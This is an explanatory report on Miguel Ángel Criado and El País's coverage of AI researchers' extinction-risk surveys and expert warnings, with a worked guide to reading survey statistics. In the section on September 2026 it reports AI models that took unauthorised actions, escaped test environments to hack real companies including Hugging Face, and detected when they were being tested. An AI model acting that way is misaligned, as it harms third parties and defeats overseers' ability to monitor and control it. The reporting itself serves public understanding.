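# Miguel Ángel Criado and El País on AI researchers' risk estimates and expert warnings

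## Criado's published record and how to read a survey figure

Miguel Ángel Criado writes about science for the Spanish newspaper El País. His articles there go back to at least 2015, and those found for this report cover human evolution, wildlife, the climate and social attitudes. Over the same years, newspapers have had to cover a less familiar kind of science story, in which artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimate the odds that their own field will end in disaster. Many of these estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has polled people who publish at leading AI venues about the technology's pace and effects. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

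An incomplete search found no article by Criado on those surveys or on expert warnings of extinction, so he may have written one.

### What Criado has written

The largest collection of Criado's work found for this report is on the website of the CILAC Forum, a Latin American science forum linked to UNESCO's Montevideo office. One page of his author archive there holds ten pieces from 3 April to 12 May 2023. They include reports on bees near high-voltage pylons, DNA from a pendant that a woman wore 20,000 years ago, elephant seals that sleep two hours a day and droughts that set in faster than they used to, as well as an interview with the geographer Emilio Chuvieco about wildfires. One of the ten involves AI, a report of 1 May on a decoder that recovers the meaning of sentences from brain scans more often than their exact words. Its headline and summary describe what the system did and do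 not mention risk.

The page stops at 12 May 2023, before the Center for AI Safety published its statement at the end of that month. The archive runs to sixteen pages with the newest pieces first, so at ten to a page, about thirty later pieces appear on earlier pages. If the forum carried anything by Criado on the statement, it would be among those thirty.

GICD, a University of Murcia website that collects science headlines from several outlets, lists some of Criado's more recent work. In spring 2026 it listed his El País article on Neanderthals who ate shellfish 115,000 years ago, mostly in the cold months. It also carried his report on Amud 7, a Neanderthal infant whose bones suggest faster early growth than in modern humans, and another on a study of which kinds of migrant thousands of people in 36 countries would prefer to admit. Criado therefore does report on large opinion studies,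 but none of those found is a study of AI researchers.

Searching for Criado's name with the word "extinction" brings up misleading results. *Extinction*, part of a large bibliography by García Landa, a scholar at the University of Zaragoza, lists two El País articles by Criado: "La sexta gran extinción está en marcha" (The sixth great extinction is under way), of 19 June 2015, and "La lucha por sobrevivir al hombre" (The struggle to survive man), of 2 November 2017. The first is about the loss of species, and the title of the second suggests the same subject. The bibliography also covers human extinction, including Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but Criado's name does not appear with work of that kind.

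Two companion lists by García Landa add little. The *El País* list includes a Criado article of 12 July 2017 on what individuals can do about climate change, published seven weeks after the first AI Impacts survey paper. The *Artificial Intelligence* list includes Spanish press articles on ChatGPT and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but has no entry under Criado. Both lists are one reader's selection, heavy on literature and philosophy (and, for *El País*, Spanish politics), so a science reporter could write a good deal about AI without being listed in either.

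Two other articles cover this report's subjects, but it is unconfirmed whether Criado or a colleague wrote them. *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025) is a copy, from the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante, of an El País article about a survey of several hundred specialists. *Os principais criadores da IA alertam para o perigo de extinção*, on the site of the Brazilian university institute IHU Unisinos, is a Portuguese text about the May 2023 warning and appears to be a translation from El País. Until someone checks the original bylines, neither article belongs in Criado's record or counts as evidence of what he thinks.

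Seven web searches and two news searches on Criado's name found nothing by him on AI surveys or extinction warnings. They also found no biography, so his training and earlier jobs are missing here. Nobody separately searched the English edition of El País, or the weeks since 2023 when a survey or a warning was in the news. His El País author page would not open, nor would the other fifteen pages of the CILAC archive. The most likely places for such an article are therefore unchecked.

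Early press coverage of the surveys does not settle the matter either. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has a summary page for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey. The page lists the BBC, Newsweek, the New Scientist, the MIT Technology Review, Business Insider and The Economist among the outlets that covered the results, along with many other international news providers it does not name. El País could easily be one of those.

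### What the researchers are forecasting

A reader can judge any report of these surveys with a few terms and some arithmetic. The first term is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, whose arrival the researchers are asked to date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used it for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is very demanding. The tasks include plumbing and nursing as well as programming, and a system that needs a person to catch its mistakes does not qualify. Neither does a robot surgeon that outperforms any human but costs ten times as much.

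News articles more often use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It usually means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary a lot, and the article that ELLIS Alicante reposted simply explains it as human-like artificial intelligence. A machine could meet the usual definition before any robot could repair a boiler, and HLMI would then still be some way off. A reporter who gives a survey's date for HLMI as the date for AGI has therefore changed the forecast, and probably made it too late.

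The wording of a survey question can change the answer even when the subject stays much the same, which survey researchers call a framing effect. The first AI Impacts survey is an example. Future Timeline's *Future milestones in AI predicted by experts* (2017), a summary for general readers, reports a 50 percent chance that AI outperforms humans in all tasks within 45 years and a 50 percent chance that it automates all human jobs within 120 years. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people ought to be able to do every job. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 75 years apart. Some respondents may have allowed for the time employers and lawmakers would take to catch up with the technology, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. An article that prints only one of the two figures is accurate, but its readers will form very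 different ideas of what the researchers expect depending on which figure it prints.

### Ten answers and the headlines they support

Each respondent answers a survey question about catastrophe with a percentage, and a newspaper has to reduce hundreds or thousands of these answers to one or two figures. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 about a survey of 2,778 researchers were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

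In an invented example, ten researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 90 percent.

The median is the middle answer. With ten answers, it is by convention the point halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Both are 5 here, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which is 148 divided by 10, or 14.8 percent. A third way to report the result is to give the share of answers at or above some threshold. Four of the ten people (the two who said 10, the one who said 25 and the one who said 90) gave at least 10 percent, so that share is 40 percent.

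An editor could now run any of these:

- Typical AI researcher puts extinction risk at 5 percent
- AI researchers put extinction risk at almost 15 percent on average
- Four in ten AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction

All of them are accurate. So is "Most AI researchers put extinction risk at 5 percent or less", since six of the ten did. Head counts are especially easy to manipulate because someone has to choose the threshold. Changing "at least 10 percent" to "more than 10 percent" excludes the two people who said exactly 10 and lowers the share from 40 percent to 20. Readers can also easily mistake "40 percent of researchers" for a 40 percent risk.

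The gap between the median and the mean comes almost entirely from one person. The respondent who said 90 contributes 9 of the 14.8 points. Had that person said 30, the mean would have dropped to 8.8 and the median would not have moved. The usual argument for reporting the median is that one eccentric or mistyped answer cannot move it far. But there is a good case for the mean too. If you have no idea which of the ten is the best judge, you might pick one at random and adopt that person's estimate. Before you know whom you will pick, your overall probability of extinction is exactly the mean, 14.8 percent. Preferring the median in effect assumes that the size of the highest answers carries little information. That may be right if the people who gave them were careless, but it is a mistake if they have thought hardest about the problem, and you cannot tell which from the percentages alone.

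The median has its own weakness, because people tend to answer in round numbers. They say 1, 5 or 10 and hardly ever 7. (An answer of 0 is probably rounding too, since taken literally it means that no evidence could ever change the respondent's mind.) Suppose slightly more ominous wording leads the two people who said 5 to say 10. The median doubles to 10, while the mean rises by only one point. A framing effect on just two respondents can therefore double the figure in the headline if they are the two in the middle.

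According to Future Timeline, the first survey's team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, replied. Even with a low response rate, 352 answers give a good picture of the whole group if people's opinions don't affect whether they reply. Participation bias arises when those who answer differ from those who don't, for instance because people who worry about AI are more eager to fill in a questionnaire about it. The bias could also run the other way if worried researchers are tired of being asked.

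The invented example shows how much missing answers could change the figure. If the ten answers came from fifty invitations, a response rate close to the real one, the forty researchers who didn't reply might each have said 1 percent, or they might each have said 10 percent.

| Case | Median | Mean | Share saying at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers | 5% | 14.8% | 40% |
| The 90 becomes 30 | 5% | 8.8% | 40% |
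| Both 5s become 10s | 10% | 15.8% | 60% |
| Forty more people, all at 1% | 1% | 3.8% | 8% |
| Forty more people, all at 10% | 10% | 11.0% | 88% |

Forty people would not all agree, so the real uncertainty is smaller than the gap between the last two rows. Survey teams can narrow it further by comparing respondents and non-respondents on facts known about both, such as country or number of citations, but not on the opinions that non-respondents never gave. Scientific American raised a similar concern about the 2,778-person survey, suggesting that it may have leaned toward an alarmist view.

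Participation bias is easy to confuse with a different problem, the choice of whom to invite. That choice determines whom a headline means by "AI researchers." In a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, 72 of the 170 people who answered came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. Even if everyone invited had replied, the result would have reflected the views of people who already took AGI seriously more than those of the field as a whole.

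Outside formal surveys, people call this kind of estimate p(doom), shorthand for one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition. Some people count only extinction, while others include futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its affairs, which can only raise the number. People often give no deadline, so one speaker may mean the next twenty years and another all of future time.

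There is also a hidden "if" in many of these estimates. Go back to one of the two respondents who said 10 percent, and suppose this person meant a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if HLMI is built, while giving HLMI only a 50 percent chance of being built this century. Leaving aside any danger from weaker systems, the chance of catastrophe this century is then

0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05,

or 5 percent. The same person, with the same beliefs, can truthfully give a p(doom) of 10 or of 5. When a newspaper sets the p(doom) of one famous scientist beside that of another, the difference between them may lie in what each took the question to be.

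## Surveys of AI researchers, from 2016 to 2026

Asking everyone the same question in a survey removes some of that ambiguity, but the wording and the people invited to answer change from one survey to the next.

Three more searches found no article by Criado on any of these surveys. In February 2015, before the first survey, El País published his article *Este programa juega mejor a los 'marcianitos' que un humano* (This program plays Space Invaders better than a human), about a Google DeepMind program called DQN. In its 2023 questionnaire, AI Impacts noted that DQN outplayed professional testers on 47 percent of Atari games after hundreds of hours of training, and asked when an AI would beat novices on half of those games after 20 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reproduces the questionnaire.

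### 2016: every task or every job

AI Impacts ran its first survey in May and June 2016. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three points, for example the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The resulting forecasts, 45 years for all tasks (HLMI) and 120 for all jobs, are where the averaged curves cross 50 percent, not the median respondent's answers. The averaged curve for HLMI crosses 10 percent after only nine years.

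The team also asked when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast probability reaches 10 percent after 20 years and 50 percent after 122, which the paper's abstract rounds to 120. Most participants got the HLMI question and a smaller group got the one about jobs, so participants did not see the mismatch between the two sets of answers.

The order of the questions seems the best explanation for the gap, though Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents to the jobs question first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated, and then gave a date for all occupations. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about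 "every task" in the abstract. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which might account for some of the delay but hardly for decades of it. Slow adoption by employers and lawmakers is probably not the main reason, because both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption, and the dates were still about 70 years apart (2047 for HLMI and 2116 for all jobs).

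Smaller changes in wording also moved the dates a long way. In 2023, respondents put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away when asked to name the year in which it would reach a given probability, but 34 years away when asked to give the probability for a given year. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asian universities expected HLMI in 30 years and those with first degrees from North American universities expected it in 74, so a different mix of nationalities at the two conferences would have changed the headline figure.

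Some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked. The averaged forecast was that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing them soon after its launch in late 2022. The respondents did much worse on their own profession. Those educated in Europe gave an even chance that the job of AI researcher would be automated within 80 years, those educated in Asia within 109 years, and those educated in North America within 124. Even the earliest of these dates, 2096, is four decades after the survey's date for surgeons.

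In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Companies have reasons to talk up their progress, and automating research may not mean doing the whole job more cheaply than a person. Still, a forecast of 2096 at the earliest now looks decades too late. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed more recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that AI experts had again underestimated the pace of progress.

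A poor record on dates does not tell us whether the same people put the risk of extinction too high or too low.

### 2023: four ways to ask about extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published the year before at any of six leading venues, up from two in the earlier surveys. It contacted 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent. Respondents forecast an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Most newspapers focused instead on the risk of extinction.

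In a general question, every participant was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant then got one of three direct questions. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, which AI Impacts added in 2023, was a variant of the basic version.

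| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share saying at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question, "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct, basic version | 1,321 | 5% | – | 47% |
| Direct, control version | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| Direct, 2023 variant | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |

The paper prints a mean only for the general question and shows the others as bars on a chart. It says that the medians for the direct questions were 5 or 10 percent without spelling out which was which, but the last column settles it. More than half of those who got the control version said at least 10 percent, so its median has to be the 10. (In one place the paper describes these shares as people who said "greater than" 10 percent. That must be a slip, because the control median would then be above 10.)

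The control version's median was twice as high, though it should have been the lowest of the direct estimates. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the most likely cause is the wording, since naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. The share answering at least 10 percent rose only from 47 to 51 percent, but that was enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

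"A 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity" is therefore a fair summary of three of the four medians, but it omits that the direct questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Also, although 2,778 people took the survey, at most 1,321 answered any one direct question. In 2022, only 149 people answered the basic version.

The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the mean fell from 14 percent to 9, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent to 38. A reporter who followed only the median would have missed that researchers had become somewhat less gloomy, or at least that the 2023 sample was less gloomy than the smaller 2022 one. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, though nearly half of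 these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

### Dietterich's objection and the checks for bias

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), to take part, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some made respondents assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents to such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis first.

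His complaint about the assumption is right in principle, since a probability that assumes HLMI should be higher than one that doesn't. But a smaller share of respondents answered at least 10 percent on the general question, which stated the assumption, than on any of the direct questions, which did not. The format may explain this. On the general question, respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes, including good ones, while a direct question named a catastrophe and left a blank for the answer.

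That is evidence for Dietterich's broader point about framing. The most striking support comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite against their own results. When Karger's team showed college graduates examples of very unlikely events before asking about existential risk from AI, their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. AI researchers are used to small probabilities and may be harder to sway. Still, nobody should treat the 5 percent as a measurement when a few sample odds can change answers that much.

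Grace and colleagues' checks address participation bias instead. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Using public information, they compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about 30 percent less likely than average to respond.

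This last figure is consistent with a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that junior people were more likely to reply. A skew toward junior people may not matter much for the extinction figures, since seniority had little effect on those answers. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, also objected that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

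Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners cannot have made up most of the sample. But none of this would detect someone like Dietterich, who stayed out because of what he thought of the questions. The paper reports that besides the 2,778 who took part, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent, including them would lower the share at or above 10 percent from 38 percent to about 32. That is a real difference, but it would not have changed the story. The 15,000 or so who never opened the survey could change the share far more. Most of them had less information about the survey when they ignored it, although the emails linked to the earlier surveys and named the team's affiliations.

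Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers take existential risk seriously. That is reasonable, as long as readers also see surveys that don't focus on existential risk.

### 2025: the AAAI survey and El País

The AAAI, Dietterich's old organisation, surveyed 475 AI academics and professionals. Of these, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 77 percent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

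This is the only one of the surveys with a known El País article. ELLIS Alicante reposted the article in April 2025, and its authorship is unconfirmed. The writer led with the 76 percent figure and described the result as strong distrust that the present path leads to human-like AI. The article quotes Nuria Oliver, the scientific director of ELLIS Alicante, who says that AGI is very far off and may never arrive.

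The survey question was about how AGI might be achieved, not when. The 76 percent would include a researcher who thinks that bigger versions of today's models will fail but a new method will succeed within five years, as well as one who thinks AGI is impossible. The result is therefore compatible with the 2023 forecast of an even chance of HLMI by 2047. Oliver's pessimism also depends partly on her definition of AGI, which includes self-awareness, while HLMI does not require it.

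### 3 percent and more than half

Two further results seem to contradict each other. In a University College London (UCL) survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In November 2026 the news site Digital Journal reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL team's survey. In June and July 2024, the team emailed a random sample of 99,516 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online preprint repository since 2020. This was a much broader group than the one AI Impacts contacts, and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone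 who started the questionnaire. The final analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those emailed. Respondents were unpaid. The survey is larger than the one AI Impacts ran in 2023, but more exposed to participation bias.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, because they think it hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field. They asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent jobs. About 126 people, or 3.4 percent, mentioned existential risk.

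That figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. The researchers used 51 categories, with separate ones for worries about aligning and controlling AI (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4 percent, about the same as malicious use, the top category. The true total would be somewhat lower, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, combines four misuse categories in the same way to reach nearly 25 percent. Karanam also says that the 3 percent gives an incomplete picture, because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

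Question wording explains more of the apparent conflict between the UCL and AI Impacts surveys than differences in who responded do, so much of it would remain if both teams had questioned the same people. Someone can believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 2023 AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers think this way. Of the 1,345 people asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86 percent said "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because of badly set goals ranked seventh. Yet 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

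The November 2026 survey is harder to judge because the summary of Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, does not give the pollster, the sample or the question. It reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. This majority does not contradict the 3 percent, because researchers can favour slowing down for many reasons. Some may worry most about jobs, or about a few companies gaining too much power.

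The 2023 AI Impacts survey is a better baseline than UCL's 3 percent for judging whether opinion has shifted. Researchers were asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35 percent chose slower progress (only 5 percent wanted it "much slower"), 27 percent chose the current speed and 39 percent chose faster progress. A rise from 35 percent to more than half would still be large, though far smaller than a rise from 3 percent.

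Some of that rise may come from the wording. The 2023 question covered all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an answer, whereas "frontier development" covers only the most advanced systems. A researcher who works on medical imaging could vote to halt frontier development without affecting their own work. Judging by the article's title, the 2026 questionnaire may have raised self-improving systems and catastrophe first, which could have increased support further. The sample could also account for some or all of the difference, but it is impossible to tell how much without knowing who took part.

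Other evidence suggests that opinion really moved. Tech Brew (2025), apparently reporting on the UCL survey, said that in 2024 researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to favour fast development. Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI capabilities could soon outrun human understanding and control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to slow AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown, and its signatories chose to sign, so they do not represent their colleagues. But more than a thousand people inside the companies signed it, four months before the survey that Sandle reported.

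## Expert warnings and the sceptics quoted in reply

Experts who warn about AI in public often leave out details they would have to give in a questionnaire. The warnings of May 2023 and September 2026 both made news around the world. Two more searches found no article by Criado on either warning, but two searches are too few to be conclusive. El País covered both warnings in articles with other bylines or no byline.

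### The 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, also signed.

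The statement gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. Someone who saw a 1 percent chance of extinction over two centuries could agree with all of it, as could someone who saw a 50 percent chance by 2030. It compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, without implying which of the three is most likely.

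El País (2023) reported the statement the same day and put the number of signatories at 350. Its opening was a little stronger than the statement because it presented AI's "risk of extinction" as the group's conclusion, although the signatories had published no analysis. The article then filled some of the statement's gaps from the newspaper's own interview with Hinton. He expected AI to overtake human intelligence in five to 20 years, but this is not a date for extinction. He also came close to describing how AI could become dangerous. He said that evolution gave people built-in goals, such as avoiding injury, but that people build synthetic minds, and he asked whether we can make sure that their goals benefit us. The article quoted no sceptic. The copy on the IHU Unisinos site has no byline.

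### Who said 10 percent in September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 or 8 September 2026 (accounts differ). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone before the decade is out, but he gave no probability.

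The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct about what AI developers believe, and said of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years. Marks's thread gave no figure either.

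Older estimates by other people circulated alongside these posts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several but did not specify what period they cover.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | None | AI kills everyone | By the end of this decade |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | None | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Next few years |
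| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | p(doom) | – |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom) | – |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) | – |

Hubinger is the only person in the table who gives a figure, a precise outcome and a deadline. Reporters can easily lose these details. Axios opened its account of the three posts by saying the researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, called Hubinger's figure close to the 10 percent that AI Impacts found in 2022 when it asked about losing control of AI. But that survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline, so a 10 percent chance that everyone dies within ten years is a far more pessimistic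 forecast.

According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays BBC reporting, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about later ones that might improve themselves. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Several events lay behind the warnings. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face. In July, staff across the industry had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards self-improving AI was risky. Two days later, at about the time of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.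 Coxon's own reasons, given in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), were that models were getting harder to monitor, partly because they can detect when someone is testing them, and that competition was pushing companies to cut corners.

Coxon's central claim is about what people inside the companies believe. Hubinger and Marks are good witnesses to that, as is Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their testimony is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because all three work on safety at the same company, known for taking these dangers seriously, and people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take such jobs.

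Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that reach alone is no evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible than earlier warnings, such as Hinton's. He cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether it is true or false.

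### El País in September 2026

El País published an article about insiders' warnings on 14 September and one about the case against those warnings the next day. Pascual (2026), in *Are we all going to die or is it just theatrics?*, reports that some experts think the industry exaggerates what its systems can do and uses fear to hide harms. These include mental health problems among users, disruption to education and work, pollution from data centres and their use of water and energy, and autonomous weapons that already kill people. Pascual also writes that these systems are already very powerful and that nobody knows how far they could go in the coming months or years.

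The newspaper's closest look at the 10 percent figure is an analysis of 27 September by Kiko Llaneras, not by Criado. Llaneras (2026), in *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?*, quotes Hubinger's post, asks whether the figure is real, and concludes that it is at least not eccentric. He cites a newly published AI Impacts survey with data from 2024, in which half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently take control away from humanity. He keeps the wording about losing control, but he calls the survey the largest of the field, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

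Llaneras also writes that the consensus has moved towards "more power and more fear" since 2024. The survey cannot show that, because its data end in 2024, and the direct questions had already produced a figure of about "half" a year earlier.

He then turns to the four scientists who shared Spain's Princess of Asturias Award in 2022 for their work on deep learning. They have much the same expertise, but their views of the risk differ widely. Hinton puts the risk at 10 or 20 percent, and Bengio put it at 20 percent in 2023. Hassabis calls it "definitely not zero and probably not negligible", while Yann LeCun thinks it is smaller than the risk from an asteroid.

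The lowest figure in the article comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. They put the chance that AI causes extinction or near-extinction before 2100 at 0.6 percent. Even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years, Hubinger's estimate would be more than 16 times as high. Llaneras adds that Metaculus forecasters consider AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 30 percent, just ahead of nuclear war at 29 percent. The 30 percent seems to be the chance that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe happened, not the overall chance of an AI catastrophe.

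Llaneras concludes that the exact number matters less than it seems, since any technology this powerful carries risks, as nuclear energy did. He is right about basic precautions. With about eight billion people, even a 0.6 percent chance of extinction amounts to 48 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of safety work. The number matters more for choices that require large sacrifices. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent might give up years of medical and economic progress to halt AI development, while someone who puts it at 0.6 percent might reasonably refuse.

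### Objections to the probability

Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, spoke at a briefing for journalists on 18 September. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) quotes him as saying that there is no basis for claiming "we are on the brink of an existential risk". Hubinger could accept that, given what he said about existing models. Axios also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The disagreement is about how quickly that could change. Barro's objection is a bigger problem for Coxon, whose deadline is only a few years away.

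Barro worries about the present. He compares AI companies to carmakers that keep making engines more powerful while nobody improves the roads, the signs or driver training.

Cristian Canton, head of AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre and a former head of AI at Meta, was blunter. "No nos va a matar a todos" (It is not going to kill us all), he told elDiario.es. He considered the warning premature and said the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions (Del Castillo, 2026, *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*). Anthropic provided evidence of that danger the same month, when it announced that it had stopped possible attempts to develop chemical weapons with its models.

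Misuse is also one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so pointing to it does not show that the probability is low. Misuse also does not explain the summer's incidents, in which, Marks wrote, models hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". Nuria Oliver said similarly at the SMC Spain briefing that, leaving deliberate cyberattacks aside, the hardest problem is that these systems can behave this way unpredictably. Alicia Ortiz de Zárate, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told the news agency EFE for *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"* (2026) that the extinction debate concerns AI agents, which act with more autonomy and less supervision than the chatbots most people know. The break-ins were far less harmful than extinction would be, but they show that AI can cause serious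 harm without a malicious user.

A more basic objection is that nobody can calculate such a probability. Hinton agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess". Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, calls estimates of annihilation useless and says people use "existential risk" to mean very different things, though it credits Hubinger with being clear. The best reply is that governments have to decide what to do anyway, and any decision assumes something about the size of the risk. Estimates are also hard to avoid. LeCun too says that any guess is a wild one, but then says doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

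### Objections to the speakers' motives

Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the AI research institute of Spain's national research council, said at the same briefing that the warnings involve marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. These charges are about why people issue warnings, and all three could be true even if the risk is 10 percent.

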